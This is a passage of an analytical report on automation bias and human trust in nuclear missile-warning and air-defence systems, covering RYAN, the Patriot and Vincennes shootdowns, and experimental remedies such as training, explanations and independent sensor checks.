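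The model was an early decision-support system. It measured relative strength and did not detect missiles or observe American intentions. Its users inferred from their own side's weakness that the United States might attack. Nobody could check that inference, because there had never been a nuclear first strike to compare it with. Horowitz and colleagues make the same objection to using machine learning to predict one. The model's single number may have looked more objective than the judgments behind it, although people who already expected an attack had chosen what data to collect.

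How much the model influenced Soviet leaders is unknown. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that the 1990 review concluded the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The review's best evidence is what Soviet forces did in November 1983 during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Documents at the National Security Archive describe more than 36 Soviet intelligence flights, helicopters moving nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them, and a week in which all other flying stopped.

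Those moves suggest real alarm, but they could have been a response to the exercise, with or without a computer score. American intelligence concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. The historian Simon Miles, working from Warsaw Pact records, has since argued that RYAN was still under construction in 1983 and that Able Archer did not bring the two sides close to war. Documents from the KGB and the Politburo support the view that some leaders were afraid, but they do not connect that fear to the model.

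Soviet leaders commissioned RYAN because they were already afraid, so calling it a case of automation bias would go too far. If its score affected them, they more likely accepted it because it confirmed what they thought, a pattern the European Leadership Network's workshop observed.

### What the record leaves out

The five alarms in the table ended without a launch, but this is weak evidence that the next one will. If every serious alarm had the same independent chance of leading to a launch, five alarms without one would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a chance as high as 45% per alarm. The alarms were not alike, so this figure only illustrates how little five cases can establish. The sample is also biased, because a nuclear war might have left no archive, and perhaps no historians, to record the alarm that led to it.

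Secrecy makes any count of false alarms unreliable. The public did not learn until 2012 that a false alarm on 28 May 1980, which showed thousands of missiles for a few seconds, had preceded the two in June. NORAD's spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment transmitted false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of this before June 1980. Bruce Blair wrote that American warning failures continued after 1980 without setting off alert measures. Much less is public about Soviet and Russian alarms, and Chinese ones are almost unknown. The known cases are probably the more dramatic ones, so they are weak evidence of how crews treat ordinary faults.

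Much of the evidence about what people thought was also recorded long after the events. Petrov gave the BBC interview thirty years later, when he knew that the alarm had been false and that the world admired him for saying so. Like the pilots in the cockpit experiments, he could have come to remember his reasons as clearer than they were. Brown wrote his memoranda at the time, but he was an official accountable for the system. Later recollections and records from the time do not fully agree where they can be compared, as with the call to Brzezinski.

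The largest gap in the record concerns trust, because no operator has ever had the chance to dismiss a warning of a real attack. Every operator known to have doubted a warning was right, but an officer who had rejected every attack warning since 1960 without looking at the evidence would also have been right every time. The nearest the record comes to a test with a real missile is March 1980, when crews took a true detection of Soviet launches seriously and then correctly judged it harmless. We cannot tell from the record whether Petrov, or the SAC officers who had learned to distrust their screens in June 1980, would have believed a true warning in time.

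## Air-defence shootdowns in which crews trusted or overrode their systems

Air-defence crews, unlike missile-warning crews, have faced real attacks as well as false alarms, and some have fired by mistake. Their work is the closest well-documented comparison to nuclear warning. A radar tracks an object, a computer helps classify it, and a person has minutes or seconds to decide whether to authorise fire.

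The two best-known cases involve the US Army's Patriot, a missile system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles, and the US Navy's Aegis, which combines a warship's radar, computers and weapons. In 2003 Patriot units in the Iraq War shot down two allied aircraft after their computers reported enemy missiles. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its Aegis system had tracked correctly. A study by Kahn and colleagues presents Patriot as an example of automation bias and the Vincennes as an example of bias against automation. Automation bias describes one of the Patriot shootdowns fairly well, but calling the Vincennes case bias against automation is misleading.

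### A missile that was a Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the shootdown. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was heading straight for them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

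The computer classified objects by their flight path and other characteristics. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. In effect, the criteria did not factor in the base rate of what was likely to be flying over Kuwait that night.

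The crew did check, by querying the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) device, which military aircraft carry to answer radio queries with a code. The device did not answer because it had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. But the lack of an answer was also one of the criteria the computer used to identify hostile missiles, so the crew's check was not independent of the computer's evidence.

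The crew lacked better ways to identify the aircraft. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query that all coalition aircraft could answer, although a power failure might have stopped the Tornado from answering that too. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio link through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. Waiting would probably have helped, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

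The Patriot crew followed its rules of engagement and had learned to "react quickly, engage early" and trust the system, but its training had not focused on recognising false alarms. Ding (2024) reports in *Machine Failing* that Patriot had already had trouble identifying friendly aircraft in exercises. Operational tests had also revealed the risk that it would mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but nobody corrected the fault or taught operators about it. The crew trusted Patriot more than its accuracy warranted, largely because the Army had not told it how inaccurate the system could be, though the Army had reason to know.

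### A launch that nobody intended

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile that destroyed the Patriot battery without hurting anyone.

Commanders had responded to the loss of the Tornado by ordering units to keep their launchers on standby. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. With the launchers on standby, batteries could stay in automatic mode without firing, which gave commanders time for a second look. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this safeguard failed. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led the Army's research into the human causes of the shootdowns.

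About a week after the F-16 incident, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor shot it down, killing the pilot.

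The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Nobody had decided to accept the computer's advice and fire, so the term "automation bias" does not describe the moment of launch well. A human was formally in the loop, since no missile could launch until a person gave an order, but that person did not understand what the order would do.

An Army board judged that there had been enough evidence to stop the interceptor in flight and recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley considered this hindsight and thought both crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

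### How the Army learned to trust Patriot

Hawley traces the problem to the origin of Patriot's automatic mode. A contractor's engineer said its logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, among aircraft, where there is much more to misidentify. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode.

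That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for crews to control each step of an interception, so they switched to automatic mode. The Army was proud of the result, and Hawley thinks this pride led to complacency and unwarranted trust in the automation. The Army then cut operators' training and employed less experienced crews.

The war had not given the Army good grounds for such confidence. Outside analysts, including Theodore Postol, disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit, and anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft. Patriot also failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran. Ding recounts that a timing error in the software had grown while the computer ran for a long time without a restart. Engineers knew of the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they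 did not expect crews to run the computer for so long. More scepticism about alarms would not have helped at Dhahran, because the system missed a real attack.

In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on the automatic mode, but it had no effect. After the 2003 shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's inquiry told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong. This is Hawley's own account, but the British inquiry independently criticised the same training. Hawley cautions that researchers can predict what kinds of error an automated system will produce far better than how many or when.

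In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are poor at watching a machine that nearly always works, and slow to regain their grasp of events when it fails. An automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules require human control.

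After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, took away the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence. Every shot now needed specific permission, and ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask. Hawley thinks this took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. Within about two weeks of firing on false tracks, Patriot was barely able to engage real targets. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

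### What the Vincennes recorded and what its crew believed

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with the data that the ship's computers had recorded on tape.

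| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| IFF signal | Only a code type that civil and military aircraft both use | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, to about 13,000 feet at launch | Descending, later given as 7,800 feet |
| Speed at launch | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Course | Inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor | Leaving the corridor to attack |

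The mistake began with the IFF signal. An operator queried the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas, but the equipment remained set to receive replies from the airport as the airliner flew away. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and another sailor labelled the airliner's track as one on the large display.

One officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Captain William Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's historical branch, adds in *The Fog of War* that a sailor checked the airline schedule but missed the flight. The room was dark, the schedule involved two time zones, and the flight was 27 minutes late.

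Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but waited because it was not emitting the radar signals expected of a fighter. As it came closer, an operator repeatedly reported that it was descending, and towards the end was yelling. The operator's own screen would have shown it climbing, and so would the screen in front of Rogers's chief adviser on air defence. The adviser passed the reports on without looking at it, and later said of the people who made them, "I had no reason to doubt them." Rogers was busy with the gunboats and relied on the adviser. The large displays Rogers was using could not show altitude in real time.

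### Distrust, misreading or expectation

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, and they repeat this in their West Point study, where they cite the case as an example of the harm that algorithm aversion can do. But Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the official investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft. That was a matter for human judgment, so the crew had no identification from Aegis to reject.

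The crew trusted each other and did not look at Aegis's accurate measurements. The investigators thought that Rogers might not have fired if the system's data had been the only source of information. In that sense the crew relied on Aegis less than its performance warranted, but the record contains no sign that they distrusted it.

Trust in Aegis may have made the accident more likely. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft with less advanced equipment. Cox reports that the frigate's captain, David Carlson, correctly judged it to be an airliner, but assumed that the Vincennes had a better picture and did not pass his judgment on. The admiral who approved the engagement had no time to verify the report of an F-14, and the investigators listed confidence in Aegis among his reasons for agreeing. Both officers trusted the cruiser's report more because of its equipment, but the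 F-14 label came from a person's mistake. An official who receives a nuclear warning by telephone could likewise struggle to tell a sensor's measurement from an operator's interpretation.

Nobody has fully explained why the crew believed the aircraft was descending. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced an attack is coming unconsciously distort data to fit that belief. The crew had several reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of Iranian action that weekend, F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the Stark, a year earlier. As the aircraft approached, one of the cruiser's guns jammed, and a violent turn threw books and equipment around the control room.

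The display may also have misled them. The investigators thought an operator could have confused altitude with range, which really was falling. Ding reports that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, operators had to work out the change by comparing readings taken at different times. After the accident, Crowe recommended looking into such an indicator for the large display.

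Another theory is that someone looked up the wrong aircraft. Aegis first labelled the airliner as track 4474, then switched to 4131, the number that the Sides was using. It later gave 4474 to an American jet far away. Cox states as fact that Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. The official investigation ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the grounds that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but the theory requires only that somebody used the old number, 4474. The investigators' timeline shows that an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds, a minute or two before the launch, when it was 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots, very close to the 445 knots that the crew reported for the airliner. The match is suggestive, but it does not prove that this operator's reading reached the captain.

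These explanations are compatible, since a crew that expected an attack would be less likely to question a wrong reading. The crew's memories were unreliable. Several sailors recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet from before or during the launch, but the investigators matched one of these recollections to the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. The pilots in the cockpit experiments similarly remembered evidence of a fire when no such evidence had been present.

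Senior officers disagreed about whether the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the final report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it settled the question, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. Crowe was defending a decision the Navy had an interest in excusing. The published investigation initially left out that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters.

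Based on traffic alone, the aircraft was more likely to be an airliner. More than a thousand commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, and Bandar Abbas had ten civilian departures scheduled that day. But Iranian fighters had taken off from the same airport during a naval battle in April. The crew had good reason to consider an attack, which made it more important to read the altitude correctly.

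### Two services, similar machines

Kahn and colleagues compared how the Army governs Patriot and how the Navy governs Aegis. Both systems can identify targets and fire on them without a human command, and both let a person stop the engagement, but the services used these capabilities differently.

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual role of automation | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several qualified sailors help to identify a track, and can do so by hand even in an autonomous mode |
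| Emphasis in training | Rote drills, fast reactions and trust in the system | Possible equipment failures and the operators' own responsibility |
| Main error in the accident | Units fired on false classifications or tracks | The crew believed its own reports over accurate data |

The comparison shows that an organisation can build reliance into its default settings and drills before any individual forms an opinion of the machine. According to Kahn and colleagues, in at least one of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. The Army's habits had made that confirmation a weak check.

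It is less certain that these policies caused the different errors. Each service had few accidents, and the two services' crews faced different threats. Ballistic missiles leave less time for judgment than aircraft do, so the Army had a better case for automation. The Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, so it may reflect lessons from the Vincennes shootdown.

The manual warns that IFF equipment may malfunction, but it also tells crews to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply arrives. The Patriot crew drew the same conclusion when the Tornado did not reply. The two services differed over how far to trust a computer, but both were prepared to treat the lack of a correct reply as a sign of attack.

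Ding argues that explanations like Kahn's start too late, because contractors had fixed the designs of both systems before operators could give useful feedback. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the Aegis software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. This helps explain the awkward displays and uncorrected faults. But poor design cannot be the whole explanation, because the Vincennes adviser had the right altitude on a screen within reach.

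### How nuclear warning differs

Air-defence crews meet real threats often enough to learn from them. Hawley counts eleven Patriot engagements in the 2003 war, two of which hit friendly aircraft. The other nine were presumably against real missiles, so a crew that trusted the system every time would usually have been right. Nuclear warning crews have much more reason for doubt, because all their attack warnings have been false. They also have no successful interceptions to make them overconfident.

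The people who fired the Patriot and Aegis missiles were trained operators or sat beside them, but a president would be further from the evidence. Rogers is the closer parallel to a president, because he acted on a trusted adviser's summary while accurate data went unread a few feet away. However, Rogers could fire with one superior's approval and the Patriot crew could fire in self-defence without asking anyone, whereas no American command post that evaluates nuclear warnings can order a launch on its own authority.

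The consequences of error differ even more. A battery that holds its fire against a real anti-radiation missile may be destroyed within a minute. If its crew considers that about as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, firing makes sense once the missile is more likely than not to be real. A mistaken nuclear launch would do far more harm, and a government with survivable forces could still retaliate after waiting, so a launch would require far more confidence that the attack was real.

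Patriot inherited its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system whose task was to fight the opening minutes of a nuclear war. Hawley thinks near-complete automation was reasonable for that task. But a person first had to authorise Safeguard to engage, presumably after deciding that the attack was real, which is the decision early-warning crews have to make.

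## Tests of training, explanation and independent checks as remedies

A remedy for relying on a machine too much can easily leave people relying on it too little, as happened when the Air Force restricted Patriot after the 2003 shootdowns. Tests of a remedy should therefore measure both whether people follow wrong advice less often and whether they reject correct advice more often. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance that covers both errors, requiring people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Simply lowering people's trust does not meet this definition, because it reduces the first error but increases the second.

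### Practising with a system that fails

People who have seen a machine fail may check it more carefully afterwards. Psychologists in Berlin tested this with a simulated spacecraft, where an automated aid raised alarms about the life-support system and diagnosed its faults. Participants could check the aid by calling up tank levels, gas flows and graphs.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students on this task and later excluded one. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid also failed to raise an alarm for two real faults during training. In the later test, the aid missed two faults and then misdiagnosed another.

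| Error during the test | Students who had practised with silent failures | Students who had only read or heard a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first unannounced fault | 18% | 80% |
| Missed the second unannounced fault | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The warning alone had little effect, but the second group learned about as much from a single failure during the test as the first group had learned from the training. Neither group learned to question a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training. Students who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent.

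Other researchers gave 45 people three and a half hours of practice with an aid and tested them a week later. For one group the aid was always right in practice, for another it sometimes misdiagnosed faults, and for a third it sometimes missed them. Those who had practised with missed faults were still very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis. The training also left the groups with different levels of trust in the aid, but these differences disappeared during the three-hour test.

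If this pattern holds for warning crews, their experience of false alarms may not have taught them to question an empty screen.

A larger experiment, reported in *Misuse of automation* by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, tested the effect of an earlier wrong diagnosis. In it, 88 engineering students worked with the same kind of aid, which gave a wrong diagnosis at the end. Nine of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail before followed that diagnosis (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had seen a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session (4.5%). By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 5% of the time.

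The early failure made students trust the aid less, but they did not ignore it. In the longer sessions, they checked 97.4% of the relevant readings before accepting a correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for students who had seen no failure, and they took no longer to decide. This is encouraging, although Reichenbach and colleagues did not measure how often students rejected correct diagnoses. The students could also get all the evidence with a few clicks, whereas a watch officer waiting for radar data cannot.

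Five of the eleven students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it, but four of those five seem not to have fully taken in what they saw. Similarly, a log showing that an officer opened the radar display would not prove that the officer noticed it was empty.

Seeing a system fail early can also make people trust it too little. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants in all. In one, by Nourani and colleagues, people who first saw a system's weaknesses made fewer errors but underestimated its abilities, while those who first saw its strengths relied on it too much. In Tao's simulated crisis, only 9.1% of those who had seen the AI fail launched in response to its false warning, but nobody tested whether they would have believed a true one.

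A course for warning crews would therefore need to include false alarms, silent failures and real attacks. But if half the alarms in an exercise come from real attacks, officers may learn to believe about half of all alarms, which would be far too many on a calm day. Instructors could reduce this risk by stating the base rate of real attacks for each scenario and grading how officers revise their estimates as evidence arrives.

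### Teaching people about the bias

Teaching people about automation bias takes fewer resources than simulating failures. Skitka compared three kinds of training among the 144 students who worked alone or in pairs in the flight simulator. Students told that they could check the aid followed an average of 3.84 of its six wrong instructions. Those told that they must check it followed 3.31, and those also taught about omission and commission errors followed 2.59. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made no difference.

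The lesson about errors reduced commission errors by about a third but had no effect on omission errors. Students who received it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is consistent with that if "prevent" means "eliminate", but reducing commission errors by about a third would still be valuable in a warning centre. The West Point cadets' low rate of following wrong advice is not evidence either way, because that experiment did not test training.

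General lessons also cannot replace knowledge of a particular machine. Kahn and colleagues recommend that organisations maintain qualification standards for how well users understand their systems. Such a standard could have required Patriot crews to know that the computer might misclassify a friendly aircraft as a missile.

### Holding people accountable

People who expect to justify a decision might check the evidence more carefully. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable verified automated aids more. But this may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make pilots accountable, but this had no significant effect on the pilots' performance.

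*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a more favourable result from a military task. Fifty-two undergraduates identified targets in a simulated battle with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, except when the researchers held them accountable. Romeo and Conti review another experiment, in which 93 people selected job candidates using an AI dashboard. Telling them the system could make errors led them to verify its output more, while emphasising their responsibility did not. Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy.

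The effect probably also depends on what people are held accountable for. Officers who expect punishment only for false alarms have a reason to doubt every warning, while those who expect it only for missed attacks have a reason to pass every warning on. A service could avoid both incentives by judging officers on whether they used the available evidence properly, even when their conclusion turned out to be wrong.

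### Explaining the advice

An explanation is supposed to let people judge advice by its reasons. If a program reports a missile because a heat source rose and faded like a two-stage rocket, an officer can check this against the sensor trace. If an opaque system produces a plausible explanation after reaching its conclusion, the explanation may be as hard to check as the conclusion.

Recent experiments suggest that explanations mainly make people accept more advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval allows a true rate with explanations of about 32% to 44%.

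In that experiment, explanations made participants less likely to reject correct advice but had no clear effect on how often they accepted wrong advice. This would be a good result for an adviser that is usually right. In the worked example of a lone satellite alarm on a calm day, however, only one alarm in a thousand is real, so the benefit would almost never apply.

Other experiments found clearer harm. Romeo and Conti describe a test in which 92 radiologists read mammograms, some with heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because radiologists focused on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. Complicated explanations can also overload people, but when the advice was wrong, very simple explanations misled psychiatrists more than detailed ones did.

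Explanations can increase confidence without improving judgment. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people. Longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people saw an AI's prediction and then its explanation. Average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation, but accuracy did not improve.

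*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem independently. A warning officer could check "no radar has confirmed this" more easily than a paragraph about an enemy's intentions.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that people overrode wrong advice measurably less often when the AI gave separate advice for each kind of data instead of one combined answer. Separate advice would seem easier to check, but several pieces of advice from one AI may look like several independent opinions. This result is a reason to show officers the sensors' own reports, and not just an AI's separate interpretation of each sensor.

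### Displaying confidence

A system can also display how likely its advice is to be right, so that people can rely on it more when that probability is higher. This works only if the probabilities are accurate. For example, about 80% of the warnings labelled as 80% likely to be real should turn out to be real.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) notes that modern neural networks often fail this test and make errors with high confidence. It also cites evidence that confidence scores have improved medical diagnoses and that showing people a range of uncertainty helps them more than showing a single figure. The research reviewed in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) suggests that displayed confidence helps people adjust their trust but does not by itself improve the decisions they make with an AI. One study it describes found that exaggerating an AI's confidence could improve people's accuracy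 by encouraging them to follow it. Such exaggeration might correct a trust gap, but it would make automation bias more dangerous when the AI was wrong.

People can learn to correct for misleading confidence figures if they see enough outcomes. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants repeatedly predicted whether an AI's answer was correct using only its stated confidence. They improved even when the researchers reversed the scale, so that high confidence meant low accuracy. Warning officers, however, have no real attacks to learn from.

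Officers also need to know whether the confidence figure describes the equipment, as NORAD's "high confidence" did in October 1979, or the probability of an attack. A display could show the two separately. The probability of an attack would have to include the base rate, which no sensor can measure.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Explanations and confidence figures help people understand a system. Another approach, which researchers call cognitive forcing, gets people to examine the evidence themselves before seeing the system's advice. The system may delay its advice, give it only on request, or ask for the user's own judgment first.

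Buçinca and colleagues tested all three with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. According to Romeo and Conti, people followed wrong advice significantly less often with cognitive forcing than with explanations, and did about equally well when the advice was right. Considering both kinds of error, this is the best result among the experiments on how to present advice. But people liked the forcing methods less, and those who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most.

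Forcing methods do not always work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such methods failed to reduce bias. The details of the method seem to matter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found that asking people to examine an AI's assumptions reduced over-reliance in a writing task without increasing mental effort. Participants thought a "what if" exercise was more helpful for giving the AI feedback, but its benefits were less consistent.

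A first judgment can also make people stubborn. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of initial confidence lowered the odds of adopting conflicting advice by about 42%. Someone with a 50% chance of changing their answer would have a 37% chance if they were one point more confident, and 25% if two points more confident. This resistance protects people from wrong advice only to the extent that their confidence is justified. In medical experiments covered by Romeo and Conti's review, doctors who judged first sometimes clung to their own view, or trusted the AI too much once it had agreed with them.

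Time pressure is a further obstacle. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, also in the review, the AI's suggestion influenced people more when they had less time for their final decision. Watch officers have about three minutes for their first verdict and may have nothing to judge until the system reports, so they could record at the start of each shift how likely they think an attack is and what evidence would change their minds. A leader could similarly state a preferred response before seeing a program's recommendation. Both ideas adapt the method used in experiments, and researchers would have to test whether they help.

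### Adding a second person

A second officer may catch a mistake that the first one misses. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka et al. (2000) tested whether crews resist automation bias better than individuals, and found that students working in pairs in a flight simulator made about as many errors as students working alone. Automation bias also persisted in two-person crews of professional pilots in a NASA simulation, though the study included no solo pilots for comparison.

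The second student contributed little. On average, participants followed wrong instructions 54% of the time. If two people each did so independently and either could stop the other, they would both accept a wrong instruction only 29% of the time. The pairs did not come close to this rate, probably in part because both students were looking at the same display.

Giving each person a veto also increases the share of true warnings that are rejected. If two officers each independently reject 10% of true warnings, and either can dismiss a warning, together they will reject 19%. A second officer should therefore contribute evidence without automatically getting a veto. Officers could also submit separate estimates before a conference begins, which would limit the deference to confident speakers that participants noticed in the European Leadership Network's workshop.

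A second officer is likely to help more if they have a separate source of data, such as the direct sensor data that showed NORAD's display was false in November 1979.

### Confirming a warning with different physics

Dual phenomenology, the pairing of satellites with radars, relies on two different physical processes. A satellite can detect the heat of a rocket motor only while it burns, in the first few minutes of flight. A radar detects radio waves reflected from the missile or its warheads after they rise above the horizon. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket motor in the infrared, but it does not produce the radar track of a missile. The moon can reflect a radar signal without producing a rocket plume, as happened at Thule in 1960.

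The sensors have different natural causes of error, so agreement between them can be strong evidence. In the worked example, confirmation from an independent radar raised the probability of an attack on a calm day from 0.1% to about 50%. The calculation depends on the signals staying independent all the way from the sensors to the person who receives the warning, and several kinds of sharing can destroy that independence.

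The simplest way for checks to lose their independence is to share a path to the display. The false attack of November 1979 entered the system downstream of the sensors, so adding more kinds of sensor would not have kept it off NORAD's display. Engineers could look for such weaknesses by inserting a false signal at each point in the chain and recording which displays it changes. They would need a separate test system to keep the false signals off the live displays.

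Two checks can also use the same piece of data, as when the Patriot crew and its computer both relied on the Tornado's failure to answer an identification query. An AI summary creates a similar risk of counting evidence twice. Suppose an official estimates a 10% chance of an attack, then reads indicators that should raise the estimate to 31%. If the official then treats an AI's summary of the same indicators as new evidence of equal strength, the estimate rises to 64%.

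Dependence between checks is harder to detect when it arises in the software. If developers train one program to interpret satellite data and another to interpret radar data, but use the same simulated attacks for both, the programs may learn the same mistaken assumptions. A single program that combines the data might learn to rely almost entirely on one sensor while its users believe that both support its conclusion. Even separate programs can lose their independence if a satellite alarm makes the radar software more likely to classify an ambiguous object as a missile.

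Sensors that rely on different physics also cannot show why someone launched a rocket. For example, a satellite and a radar could both have correctly detected the Norwegian research rocket of 1995.

Requiring confirmation can also cause a government to reject a true warning. An enemy might destroy or blind one type of sensor. On Blair's timeline, a radar may not detect the missiles until 6 to 11 minutes after the watch team's first report. Waiting is riskier for a government whose weapons might not survive an attack.

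In the table below, "time" means time during an alarm and excludes earlier training.

| Remedy | Following wrong advice | Rejecting correct advice | Time | Tests on realistic warning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practising with failures | Falls, mainly for the type of failure practised | Poorly tested; early failures can make people underrate a system | Little, if evidence is easy to check | Tao's simulated nuclear crisis, but only with a false final warning |
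| Teaching about automation bias | Commission errors fell by a third; omission errors did not fall | Unknown | Little | None; students in a flight simulator |
| Accountability | Mixed results | Unknown; may depend on which errors bring blame | Time to check | None for missile warning; pilots in simulators and students identifying targets |
| Explanations | Usually little change; sometimes rises | Can fall | Time to read and check | None |
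| Displayed confidence | Can fall if the figures are accurate | Can fall if the figures are accurate | Seconds | None |
| Judging before seeing the advice | Often falls | No clear rise in one experiment; confident people may reject more | Time for a first judgment | None that compared it with seeing the advice first |
| A second person with the same display | Little or no change | Can rise if each person has a veto | Time to confer | None for missile warning; crews in flight simulators |
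| An independent sensor | Falls sharply if the sensors share no faults | Can rise if both sensors must agree | About 6 to 11 minutes for radar after the first report | Real false alarms, but never a real nuclear attack |

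## Current and planned uses of AI in nuclear systems, and the promise of human control

The United States already uses AI in nuclear early warning, if the term includes rule-based programs. Such programs merge data from several command centres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the report of a workshop for 30 officials and specialists. The federation thinks the military is probably also exploring machine learning, but could not establish whether it is considering generative AI.

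Shanahan, a retired general, seems to contradict this. He wrote in September 2025 that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. The two accounts probably differ over what counts as AI, since many people would no longer use the term for a set of if-then rules. But definitions may not explain the whole difference, because the federation also writes that American commands have used "narrow AI tools" for years to process early-warning data, though it does not name the tools.

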